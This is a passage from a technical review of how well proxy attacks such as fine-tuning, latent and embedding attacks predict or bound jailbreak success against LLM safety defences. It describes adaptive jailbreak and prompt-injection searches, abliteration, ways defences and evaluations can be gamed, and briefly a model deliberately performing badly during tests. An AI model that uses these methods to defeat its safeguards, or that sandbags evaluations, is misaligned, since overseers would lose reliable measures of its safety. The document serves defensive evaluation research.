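|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | Raises the model's error on harmful text but not on other text | 25% | 27% | 67% |
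| RMU | Disturbs activations on harmful text | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | Does the same while latent attacks try to undo it | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | Makes harmful representations resemble noise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate ignorance | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | Moves activations on harmful topics in unrelated directions | 26% | 28% | 66% |
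| TAR | Simulates fine-tuning attacks during training | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | Removes directions in the activations that harmful knowledge relies on | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Across all 65 models, the embedding attack, the latent attack, pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia tended to work better on the models where prompt attacks worked better. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models that had forgotten biology without losing general ability, so broken models counted for little. They report p-values near zero, but treat them only as a rough guide because the 65 results are not independent.

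Fine-tuning on biology papers was less useful for prediction but was a much stronger attack. The better of its two versions did at least as well as the strongest prompt on 64 of the 65 models. The table suggests why this attack did not rank the defences well. Apart from TAR, which had damaged the model's fluency, every defended model ended up between 57% and 71%, so there was little variation left to predict. Prompts did better against RMU than against representation rerouting (34% vs. 28%), but tampering did worse (57% vs. 66%). Across the eight defended models, the rank correlation between the last two columns is about −0.15, though eight models are too few to estimate it well.

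Any new facts the models learned from fine-tuning on biology papers probably explain only part of the recovery. One training step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, so most of that knowledge must have been in the weights already. It is less clear whether any prompt could reach it. The fine-tuning result was a useful warning if a future jailbreak can, but it greatly overstated the risk from prompts if none can.

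WMDP-Bio itself adds some uncertainty. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it. Every defended model in the table scored below 46% under the strongest prompt, so a few points gained under attack might reflect better guessing instead of recovered biology knowledge. Better guessing could also raise scores under both kinds of attack, making the two sets of scores look more closely related than they are.

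### A secret attack and a different exam

Fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the UK AI Security Institute's secret attack on 60 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the five public attacks on 64. Correlations with the secret attack's success were also weaker, although pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia still tracked it.

Some decline is to be expected. Che and colleagues compared several tampering attacks with the public prompts and then picked out the ones that exceeded them, so the figure of 64 describes the same results the rule is based on. The secret attack came closer to testing the rule on new data.

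They then replaced WMDP-Bio with the institute's own test of dangerous biology capabilities. Models' scores on the two tests were correlated (0.64), so the researchers first removed the part of the institute's scores that WMDP-Bio scores could predict. Tampering success was only weakly related to what remained, again except for pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia. A proxy calibrated on one set of questions may therefore be a poor predictor of results on another, even within the same subject.

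Evaluators will usually have some jailbreak results already, so Che and colleagues also tested whether adding tampering results improves predictions. They used linear regression to predict the success of the strongest input-space attack on each model, leaving out all the checkpoints from one unlearning method at a time. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

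The comparison favours tampering because the researchers reported the best set of predictors with and without it. The five available input-space attacks form only 5 sets of four. Adding six tampering attacks gives 330 sets, including the original 5, so the best result could only stay the same or improve. Che and colleagues still think the test may understate the value of tampering. The two strongest input-space attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, had a correlation of 0.88 with each other, so leaving one out still left a similar attack among the predictors. Real attackers may devise less familiar attacks. When the goal was to predict average success instead of the strongest attack's success, tampering results gave no consistent improvement.

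### Where the bound failed

The undefended model in the first row of the table is a clear exception, though it is not among the 65 models. The strongest prompt raised its accuracy from 70% to 75%, but the strongest tampering attack reached only 71%. Fine-tuning had no suppressed knowledge to release in this model, while a well-chosen prompt could still improve its exam score.

Che and colleagues found a similar exception when they tested jailbreaks on nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning did better than the strongest of the five input-space attacks on all eight versions meant to refuse harmful requests, but worse on the ninth, which its developer had trained to comply with any request. The bound may therefore be least reliable for models with weak or no defences, although evaluators need it less for those models because ordinary prompts already show the danger.

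A more worrying exception was Cascade, a proprietary attack from the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. Tampering success correlated with Cascade's success across the nine models but did not generally exceed it. Che and colleagues point out that Cascade is a leading attack and uses several turns, whereas their own attacks used one. Future attackers will also be able to use several turns, so an evaluator who tests only single-turn tampering should not claim that the results bound the success of multi-turn attacks.

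Results from the nine models also gave no clear evidence that tampering predicted the five ordinary input-space attacks. With so few models, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

### How much one exception in 65 proves

One exception in 65 is a rate of 1.5%, but the true rate could be higher. If the models are independent, the 95% upper limit is the rate *p* at which an evaluator would see one exception or none only 5% of the time:

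(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05

With *n* = 65, the limit is about 7%, but the models came from only eight methods. If the methods are the independent units and one of them produced an exception, *n* is 8 and the limit rises to about 47%. In that case, the results can't rule out that the bound fails for almost half of new methods.

The true figure is probably somewhere in between. If the correlation is 0.8, as in the earlier design-effect example, the 64 checkpoints carry about as much information as 10 independent models. One exception in 10 gives an upper limit of 39%.

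The secret attack produced five exceptions, which would put the limit at about 16% if each model is treated as independent. If each method is treated as independent instead, the limit depends on how many methods produced the exceptions. It is again 47% if all five were checkpoints of one method, and 89% if they came from five different methods.

An evaluator would need 59 independent defences with no exceptions, or 93 with one, to show with 95% confidence that the exception rate is below 5%. All these limits assume that new defences resemble the old ones. They also apply only to the attacks in the test, so testing more defences would not show whether the bound holds against a new kind of attack.

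### Plain requests as a rival proxy

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested low-compute proxies on a more varied set of 33 open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Phi. The held-out attacks were GCG, PAIR, BEAST, two other automated attacks and a collection of human-written jailbreaks. Together, they produced 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and the researchers counted a request as successful if any of its prompts worked.

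They compared three proxies: an embedding attack, *prefilling* (starting the model's answer for it with a compliant phrase), and sending the harmful request with no attack.

Plain requests did best at ranking the models from different families. Their rank correlation with the combined attacks was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two proxies. Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.83 for plain requests, so ignoring ties, plain requests and the combined attacks put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order.

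But plain requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the combined attacks almost always broke. Plain requests would therefore be useless as an upper bound. Che and colleagues found the opposite with fine-tuning on biology papers, which gave a good bound for most models but predicted poorly.

Plain requests are also much faster to run. On one high-end processor, the full set of attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per request, the embedding attack about 5 seconds and a plain request about 1. But with fewer than 50 requests, the embedding attack ranked models better, because many robust models refused every plain request and tied at zero. Beyer and colleagues expect the number of requests needed to grow as models become more robust.

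The correlation of 0.94 may be somewhat too high. Both measurements used the same requests, which can give them shared errors, and some of the 33 models were versions of one model with different amounts of the same safety training. Embedding attacks might also have done better with more tuning. Still, an evaluator who wants only a ranking should check whether a tampering attack gives a better one than simply asking.

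### One model is one training run

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, show why it matters that Che and colleagues tested relatives of a single model. They took models from other researchers, who had done three complete training runs on each of 25 collections of text. Runs on the same collection differed only in their *seed*, which sets the random starting weights and the order of the text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in different orders, for a total of 150 models with 1 billion parameters each.

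Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how closely their success rates on individual prompts agreed, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers:

| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.984 |
| The same text, but different training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the text nor the training run | 0.779 |

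Two safety-trained copies of one run broke on nearly the same prompts. Repeating the original training with another seed made a large difference, and changing the text as well added little. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run from its original seed, small differences in how the processors did the calculations still produced a different model. It did not reproduce the original pattern, and the average correlation was only 0.844.

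Some of the prompts combined harmful requests with 91 standard jailbreak templates. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a safety-trained copy from the same run in 67% of pairs, but it was the best on a model from another run with the same text in only 27%. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points, their order reversed about 2% of the time on a copy from the same run and about 25% of the time on a model from a different run.

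If a proxy predicts GCG's success on one base model, an evaluator can't assume that it will do so on another, even one trained on the same text. Repeating the test on several base models would show whether the relationship holds. An evaluator who instead compares the proxy with the strongest attack has to search for that attack on each model, because the strongest jailbreak may change from year to year.

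Success carried over in part. When the tenth of prompts that broke one model most often were run again with the same text, they succeeded only about 7% less often. Looking only at the best template is also a demanding test, because two almost equally good templates can easily swap places. A bound on the strongest of many attacks may be steadier than a prediction about any one of them, but Chang and colleagues did not run proxy attacks. Their judge also missed many refusals on jailbreak prompts, although human labels for four of the models showed the same pattern.

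### Attackers who study the defence

The five held-out attacks in Che and colleagues' study were general-purpose methods, but real attackers can study a particular defence and keep changing their approach until something works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this to 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

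Each attack repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next prompts. One version used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. Another mutated and recombined the most successful prompts, with a language model suggesting the changes. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences in an online competition. Where automated and human attacks could be compared, the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, and the human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

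Many of the 12 defences were meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. A fixed set of injections had a reported success rate of 2% against one of these defences, MetaSecAlign, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Among the jailbreak defences, an adaptive attack reached 100% against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO, a protective prompt that its developers had optimised against earlier attacks.

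Circuit Breakers is another name for representation rerouting, the method with the best overall unlearning score in Che and colleagues' study. Their strongest prompt changed its biology accuracy by only 2 points, but tampering changed it by 40. Adaptive prompts later succeeded, so the tampering result looks like the better warning. However, the two studies tested different kinds of harm. Almost every defence that Nasr and colleagues tried also failed, so any proxy that predicted failure would have looked good.

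Their results are a bigger problem for predictive claims. Suppose an evaluator fits a line between a proxy and a fixed set of jailbreaks, and it correctly predicts that those jailbreaks will succeed 2% of the time against a new defence. If an adaptive attacker succeeds 96% of the time, the prediction is 94 points too low for that attacker, despite the excellent statistical fit. Ranking defences also becomes much less useful when most of them fail against a determined attacker, because the differences between them nearly disappear.

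Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and, in some cases, information such as a detector's confidence score, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be for a typical user. An evaluator's claim should therefore specify the attacker's computing budget and knowledge. At least some of the held-out attacks should be run with the same budget and allowed to adapt to each defence.

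### When the attacker supplies the knowledge

Fine-tuning can also fail where a prompt succeeds. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models had never learned the material, so fine-tuning had little to bring back. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, far more than Che and colleagues used, so a fine-tuning attack that used little compute would have found almost nothing.

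The researchers then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. In the "closed-book" version, the model saw only the question. In the "open-book" version, the prompt also included the summary, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book test because they could still read and use dangerous information in the prompt.

An evaluator who treated the fine-tuning result as an upper limit on what any prompt could elicit would have been wrong. Supplying a paper is an attack that works through the input alone, though it is not a jailbreak in the usual sense because these models were not refusing the questions. This attack also matters for any model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues note that the extra danger may be limited when the information is easy to find, since an attacker could read it without the model's help.

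Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the supplied papers, but none of the defences resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with the open-book prompt. That combination is a better proxy when an evaluator wants to bound what a model could do with outside documents, because it tests both what the model knows and how it uses new information.

### Leaving out whole families of attack

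If an evaluator leaves out GCG but keeps AutoPrompt, the held-out attack is not very new. A harder test leaves out every attack of one kind. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sort 34 jailbreak methods into seven families and give the year of each, which is enough to set up such a test:

| Family | How it works | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Searches using gradients, probabilities or similar signals | 2 | 6 | 1 |
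| Shuffle | Reorders or slightly alters the text | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Language model | Has another model write and improve prompts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strategy | Uses human-designed persuasion, framing or disguise | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Multi-round | Steers the model over several turns | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Flaw | Exploits weaknesses such as poor handling of rare languages | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Template | Varies a set of ready-made prompts | 1 | 0 | 0 |

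The evaluator assigns each attack to a family before seeing any results. To test a predictive claim, they fit the proxy to six of the seven families, predict how well attacks from the seventh succeed against defences that were also left out, and repeat this for each family. They should compare the errors with those for a new attack from a family used in the fitting. An average could hide one family that the proxy fails completely to predict, so the evaluator should also report the error for the worst family.

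A bounding claim involves no fitted line, but the evaluator could still choose the proxy or its settings because they beat a particular family of attacks. To avoid this, the evaluator makes those choices using six families and then compares the proxy with the strongest attack in the seventh. By Xu and colleagues' definitions, three of Che and colleagues' five input-space attacks (GCG, AutoPrompt and BEAST) belong to the log-probability family. None of the five belongs to the shuffle or multi-round families, so Cascade was an especially useful addition.

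Seven families is still a small sample. Even if a proxy beat all seven, the chance that the next family would beat the proxy could be as high as 35% (the 95% upper limit). That limit assumes the next family is like a random draw from the same source, which is optimistic when attackers are looking for whatever the existing families missed.

Splitting attacks by publication date matches the evaluator's real position more closely than splitting them at random. The evaluator picks a cutoff date, chooses the proxy using only attacks published before then, and tests defences from that time against later attacks. Attackers who have since studied those defences may have found weaknesses that a random split of old attacks would miss. Nasr and colleagues in effect ran this kind of test on 12 defences.

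Later attacks can still belong to earlier families, however. With a cutoff at the end of 2023, the table has 9 earlier attacks and 25 later ones, but only 2 of the later ones, the shuffle attacks, come from a new family. An evaluator should therefore use both tests and report the results for new families separately. The date test also needs models whose training ended before the cutoff, since a newer model may have learned to refuse the later attacks.

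Predicting how an attack will do with more attempts is much easier than predicting how a new attack will do. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) studies attackers who try many random variations of a harmful request. In its model, each request has a base difficulty, and each variation adds a random barrier that the answer has to overcome. With five fitted parameters, the model used results from up to 100 variations to predict the success rate after 10,000. It does not describe attacks such as GCG or PAIR, which learn from earlier attempts. A good forecast of an attack's success with more attempts is not evidence about a new attack.

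### What theory says about unforeseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, worked out when resistance to one attack guarantees resistance to another. They studied image classifiers, which attackers fool with small changes to a picture. Let *S*(*x*) be all the changed versions of an input *x* that the known attacker can use, and *T*(*x*) those available to the future attacker. The model's risk under *S* is its average loss when the attacker picks the most damaging option for each input:

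*L_S* = average of max loss(*x′*), over *x′* in *S*(*x*)

If every option in *T* is also in *S*, then *L_T* ≤ *L_S*, and Dai and his co-authors call the future attacker *foreseen*. This inequality generalizes the subset argument for embedding attacks. If *T* contains everything in *S* and more, the attacker is *unforeseen*, and *L_S* alone sets no upper limit on *L_T*.

A limit is still possible if the model's internal features barely change under the new attack. Let *V_T* be the largest distance between the features of any two inputs in *T*(*x*), averaged over *x*. Let σ limit how strongly the classifier's output responds to a change in its features, and ρ how strongly the loss responds to a change in the output. Then:

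*L_T* − *L_S* ≤ ρσ*V_T*

For example, if ρσ is 2 and *V_T* is 0.05, the new attack can raise the average loss by at most 0.1.

The evaluator cannot measure *V_T* because nobody knows *T* yet. Dai and colleagues therefore add an *expansion function*, a rule that limits *V_T* based on how much the features move under the known attack. With such a rule, training the model to keep its features steady under the known attack also protects it against the new one. In their experiments, this training improved resistance to several unforeseen attacks on images.

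For jailbreaks, an evaluator would have to assume the expansion function, and it is hard to see what would justify that assumption. A new jailbreak can be a long conversation that shares no words with any known attack, so small feature changes under known attacks don't imply small changes under the new one. Fine-tuning fits neither of the two cases, because it changes the model instead of choosing from a larger set of inputs.

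*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021), another theoretical paper, has a similar gap. It shows that training with access to one imperfect attacker can guarantee low error against that attacker's future attacks, but leaves open whether the guarantee could cover a whole family of attackers.

### Will the surrogate survive a change of study?

Biostatisticians face a related problem when they validate a surrogate in old trials and then rely on it in a new one. In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao and Parast (2026) estimate the probability that a treatment in the new trial harms patients even though it improves the surrogate. They call this the *resilience probability*, a slightly confusing name because a low value is good.

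Their method allows the relationship between surrogate and outcome to change from trial to trial. For the treated and untreated groups separately, it uses the old trials to estimate an average curve relating the two and how much individual trials differ from that curve. It then draws many plausible curves for the new trial, simulates outcomes from each using the new surrogate results, and counts how often the treatment does harm.

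A simplified version for proxy attacks shows where the risk comes from. Suppose fine-tuning works on 60% of requests to an undefended model. A jailbreak works on 50% of those requests and 10% of the others, or 34% overall. A new defence cuts fine-tuning's success to 30%. On earlier defended models, the jailbreak worked on an average of 50% of the requests where fine-tuning still succeeded and 20% of those where it failed. The forecast for the new defence is:

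0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20% = 29%

This looks like a 5-point improvement, but those two jailbreak rates may vary between defences. Suppose they vary independently and follow normal distributions with standard deviations of 10 and 8 points. The forecast then has a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, and there is a 22% chance that the jailbreak's success rate will rise above 34%. Most of the uncertainty comes from requests where fine-tuning fails, because they now make up 70% of the total. An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by studying jailbreaks on those requests.

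In simulations with ten old trials and 100 patients in each group, Hsiao and Parast's flexible curves gave an average estimate of 76% when the true risk was 77%, and 8% when it was 8%. Straight lines put the 8% risk at 84%, so choosing the wrong shape can cause a very large error.

The method was less convincing on real data. Hsiao and Parast used a schizophrenia trial, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study and a short symptom scale as a surrogate for a longer one. They held out two psychiatrists and used the other 26 to estimate the risk of the surrogate paradox for each. The estimate was 15% for the psychiatrist whose patients showed the paradox and 2% for the other. The order was right, but the standard errors were 35 and 31 percentage points, so it could easily have been luck. An evaluator with eight defences should expect at least as much uncertainty.

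*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* covers another kind of change, where the new patients differ from the old ones. It aims to measure how much of the treatment's effect on each individual the surrogate explains. Trials can't show that directly, so the method takes the worst case among the possibilities that fit the data. If the surrogate gets the direction of the effect wrong in any of those possibilities, the measure shrinks towards zero. The method then reweights the old results to match the new patients' characteristics.

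Evaluators can avoid the worst-case step by testing each request on both versions of the model, but a good score would still not rule out the paradox. In the earlier 100-request example, the best multiplier for predicting each change in the jailbreak result from the change in the fine-tuning result is 0.3. Predictions made with this multiplier explain 30% of the jailbreak effect by this measure, but they show the jailbreak's success rate falling by 12 points when it actually rises by 30.

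Reweighting could help an evaluator who had calibrated a proxy mostly on chemistry requests and wanted to use it for biology, if the old data included enough of both. It assumes that the proxy and the jailbreak are related in the same way for similar requests in both settings. A new jailbreak could change that relationship even if the requests stayed the same.

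## How a proxy attack can be gamed, and what counters it

A proxy can stop working even if the requests and the jailbreaks stay the same, because developers can tailor their models to it. This can happen even in good faith, as when a developer builds a defence against fine-tuning and an evaluator mistakes its effect on the proxy for an effect on jailbreaks.

### Three more defences

In the earlier invented study of eight defences, cuts in proxy success explained 78% of the variation in cuts in held-out success. Suppose the evaluator publishes that result, and three developers then build defences to do well on the proxy:

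| Defence | Cut in proxy success | Held-out cut predicted from the first eight (95% interval) | Actual held-out cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50 | 39 (16 to 63) | 5 |
| 10 | 60 | 47 (22 to 72) | 0 |
| 11 | 55 | 43 (19 to 67) | 3 |

All three defences easily pass the 26-point threshold, but their actual results fall below their prediction intervals. When the evaluator refits the line to all 11 defences, *R²* drops from 0.78 to 0.05 and the slope from 0.74 to 0.19. Even a 100-point cut in proxy success would then no longer predict a benefit with 95% confidence. Adding defence 10 alone would have lowered *R²* to 0.22.

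The original figure of 0.78 was correct for defences that nobody had optimised against the proxy, but it doesn't apply to defences that have been optimised that way. An association validated before optimisation therefore doesn't justify using the proxy afterwards. The pooled figure of 0.05 isn't a good guide either, because it mixes the two classes of defence.

Biostatisticians recheck a surrogate endpoint when a new class of drug appears. Evaluators could do the same with a proxy attack by treating models built with the proxy in mind as a new class. This is harder to apply because a drug's class is usually clear from its chemistry, but an evaluator can't tell from a model's weights whether the developer was tracking the proxy.

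### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of this failure, which need different remedies.

In the *regressional* kind, the best score is partly due to luck. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model, each with a true proxy success rate of 40%, and tests each on 200 requests. The lowest measured rate will average about 34%, although no version is better than the others. Retesting the chosen version on new requests removes this error.

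The *extremal* kind occurs when optimisation pushes the measure outside the range where anyone has checked it. A defence that cut proxy success by 90 points would be far beyond the 60-point maximum in the original study. But checking the range would not have caught the three added defences, whose cuts of 50 to 60 points were all within that range.

The problem is *causal* if the developers changed the proxy result by a route that doesn't affect jailbreaks, for example by making the weights harder to retrain. It is *adversarial* if they knew the route didn't affect jailbreaks and exploited that. The numbers would look the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs checks that don't depend on knowing the developers' motives.

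### Training against the proxy

The most direct way to lower an attack's success rate is to use the attack in training. In *latent adversarial training*, the developer does this with a latent attack. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, repeat two steps. They first search for a disturbance δ, within a size limit, that makes a harmful answer to the request *x* as probable as possible. They then adjust the weights θ to make a refusal more probable while the disturbance is still in place:

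attacker: choose δ to minimise loss(harmful answer | *x*, δ, θ)

defender: change θ to minimise loss(refusal | *x*, δ, θ)

They disturb four layers at once. To keep the model useful, they also train it on ordinary conversations or penalise changes to its harmless answers.

TAR applies the same idea to fine-tuning. Its developers run a simulated 64-step fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, measure how well the copy still resists, and adjust the original weights to make the attacked copy safer. The objective is:

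minimise λ₁ × (average harm after the attack) + λ₂ × (loss of general ability)

The two λ values set the balance between safety and usefulness. Calculating how each original weight affects all 64 steps would take too much compute, so the developers treat the attack's change to the weights as fixed when computing the adjustment. According to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the defended model averaged 35% on questions about dangerous biology after a range of fine-tuning attacks, while the undefended model averaged 70%.

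An evaluator who runs a fine-tuning attack on a TAR model may be using an attack similar to those the model was trained to resist. The clearest sign of this problem is protection that weakens as attacks differ more from the ones used in training. TAR's developers found that its resistance varied against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the training range. They had also added some test attacks after finding that these broke earlier versions, which is a sensible way to build a defence but meant that the final test was not fully independent.

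A model trained to resist one attack can even be more vulnerable than before in other ways. Qi and colleagues tested the updated TAR model on two sets of harmful requests that were not specific to biology. The share it answered rose from 4% to 19% on one set and from 22% to 32% on the other. They suggest that training against fine-tuning may have made the model forget some of its original refusal training. TAR's developers were trying to remove knowledge about weapons, not to strengthen refusals, but an evaluator who used the fine-tuning result as a proxy for jailbreaks in general would have missed this increase.

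### Making the attack's search fail

Most proxy attacks follow gradients, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradients useless while leaving the weakness in place. Researchers first met this problem in image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on making gradients useless.

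For example, a defence might round every pixel value before the classifier sees the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. Athalye and his colleagues kept the rounding when they ran the classifier but ignored it when they calculated the gradient. The resulting approximation was good enough to guide the search. They used other techniques on defences that added randomness or made gradients explode or vanish. Against six of the seven defences, the attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 10%.

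They also listed five warning signs. Each has a plausible equivalent for proxy attacks, though nobody has established that these work as well on language models:

| Sign in an image classifier | Possible equivalent in a language model |
|---|---|
| One large step beats many small ones | One step of fine-tuning elicits more than 50 steps |
| An attack without gradients beats one with them | A typed jailbreak beats an embedding attack that controls the same positions |
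| Random changes work where the search fails | Random disturbances elicit answers that the latent attack missed |
| A larger permitted change doesn't help | Raising the limit ε doesn't raise success |
| An unlimited change sometimes fails | An unlimited embedding attack tailored to one request can't force a harmful answer |

The second sign fits especially well because, by the subset argument, a prompt can do better only if the search has missed something. The first sign is weaker, since long fine-tuning can also damage a model. The last doesn't suit unlearned models, which may no longer contain the answer. Finding none of the signs isn't proof either, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

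A similar problem arose during TAR's development. In an early version, the developers trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss. The model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of the attack, but the loss stayed low in later steps, so the attacker soon recovered. The developers then switched to an objective that affected the whole attack, but the released model still had the early gradient spikes that Qi and colleagues got past with a longer warm-up.

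A defence can also slow fine-tuning without changing the model's answers. SpecDef, introduced by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, takes the directions in which a weight matrix stretches its input most and multiplies the stretching by a large factor. It then adds a layer that cancels the multiplication, so the output stays the same. But the loss now curves much more sharply in some directions, and the largest safe learning rate for ordinary gradient descent is about 1/*L*, where *L* is the largest curvature. If *L* rises 10,000-fold, the learning rate has to fall by the same factor, which slows training in every other direction.

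The defended model gives the same output as the original for every prompt, so a jailbreak works just as often as before. A fine-tuning proxy could still record a large improvement, as with defence 10. Rosati and colleagues wanted to make public weights harder to misuse, not to stop jailbreaks, so they were not gaming anything. They also proved that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore fast training by enlarging the model, with overhead that grows only in proportion to the model's size. An evaluator with the same knowledge could presumably repair the proxy that way.

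RepNoise has a similar limit. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that it neither improved nor worsened the model's safety in ordinary use. The paper recommends using RepNoise alongside other defences rather than in place of them.

### Defences that ruin the model

*Self-degrading* defences let the attacker fine-tune the model but make it useless in the process. Kuo and colleagues explain how one of them, SEAM, does this. During training, SEAM compares the change in weights that would make harmful answers more probable with the change that would improve harmless ones. It pushes the two changes towards opposite directions:

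minimise cosine(gradient for harmful answers, gradient for harmless answers)

If the cosine reaches −1, every step towards harmful answers is also a step away from general competence.

This could protect a model whose weights are public, because an attacker gains little from a model that no longer works. But a jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so it never triggers the damage. Kuo and colleagues used *abliteration* to show that the harmful knowledge was still there. They found the direction in the activations that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, then removed it from the weights of one layer at a time. On one set of requests, attack success against SEAM rose from 2% to 73%, compared with 85% for the undefended model under the same attack. Success against TAR rose from 5% to 26%.

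A request counted as a success if any of 96 configurations worked, which favours the attacker. But ten configurations chosen using separate requests still reached a 70% success rate against SEAM. Abliteration is itself a tampering attack, so these results don't measure how often jailbreaks succeed.

Self-degradation doesn't always happen as intended. Hossain and colleagues tested Self-Degraded Defense on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. After malicious attacks that kept the loss of ability within the researchers' limit, the defended models' average harmfulness was within 0.04 of the undefended models'. The researchers' search had found attack settings that avoided the intended degradation.

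If the search finds no such settings, the evaluator should report that the attack gave no usable result instead of recording a success rate of zero. The same caution applies if a model resists elicitation, for instance by deliberately performing badly during a test.

### Choosing an easy test

A developer can make a defence look good without changing it by choosing an attack it can withstand. Hossain and colleagues showed how much the choice of attack matters by tuning two defences against a weakened LoRA attack: Booster, which is meant to reduce the effect of harmful training steps, and a version of TAR. The attack used at most 64 training steps, and only 2% of its training examples were harmful.

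They first searched for the strongest settings of the weakened attack on each undefended model, then for the defence settings that resisted it best. Finally, they searched again for the strongest settings of both the weakened and the full-strength attack on the tuned defence. Under the weakened attack, Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The full-strength attack raised harmfulness to 0.82 or more for every configuration of both defences, tuned or not.

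Booster's result on Qwen3-8B did not depend on one attack setting, because the researchers searched the settings again after tuning the defence. Booster might help when customers accidentally include a few harmful examples in their training data. But an evaluator who treated 0.07 as a ceiling on what a determined attacker could do would be badly wrong.

The learning rate alone can have a similar effect. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model that began with 29% accuracy on dangerous biology questions. At a learning rate of one millionth, accuracy reached only 31% after 510 steps. At five millionths, it reached 61% after an average of 126 steps. A developer who reported only the result at the lower rate could make the model seem more resistant to fine-tuning than it is, even if every number were correct.

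The choice of judge can hide harm too. Suppose an attack on an undefended model gets 60 full answers, 20 partial answers and 20 refusals from 100 requests. After the defence is added, it gets 10 full answers, 70 partial ones and 20 refusals. The attack's measured success rate falls from 60% to 10% if the judge counts only full answers, but stays at 80% if it also counts partial ones. If the evaluator has saved the answers, rescoring them with another judge and some human labels will reveal the difference.

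A developer might also run several proxies and report only the best result. If a useless defence has a 5% chance of passing any one proxy, and the results are independent, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Real proxies often fail together, which lowers that chance, but the evaluator still needs to know how many the developer tried.

### When training on a proxy makes a model safer

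Practising for a test can also teach the subject. If latent attacks and jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, training against the first should help with the second, and Sheshadri and colleagues found good evidence that it can. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct against several attacks that they had not used in training:

| Attack | Original model | With extra refusal training | With latent and embedding attacks added to that training |
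|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Starting the answer with a compliant phrase | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The middle column separates the effect of adversarial training from the effect of more refusal training. Extra refusals account for most of the improvement against GCG, but they made PAIR more successful. Adding the latent and embedding attacks lowered attack success in every row. General ability declined slightly, with accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam falling from 64% to 61%. The researchers still found prompts by hand that jailbroke the model, and they warn that their automated judge sometimes mistook harmless answers for successful attacks.

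The benefit varies by attack. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of latent adversarial training to Qwen2.5-7B and scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100. The average score fell from 50 to 7 under GCG and from 34 to 18 under TAP, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Under CodeChameleon, which hides the request in program code, it fell only from 23 to 20.

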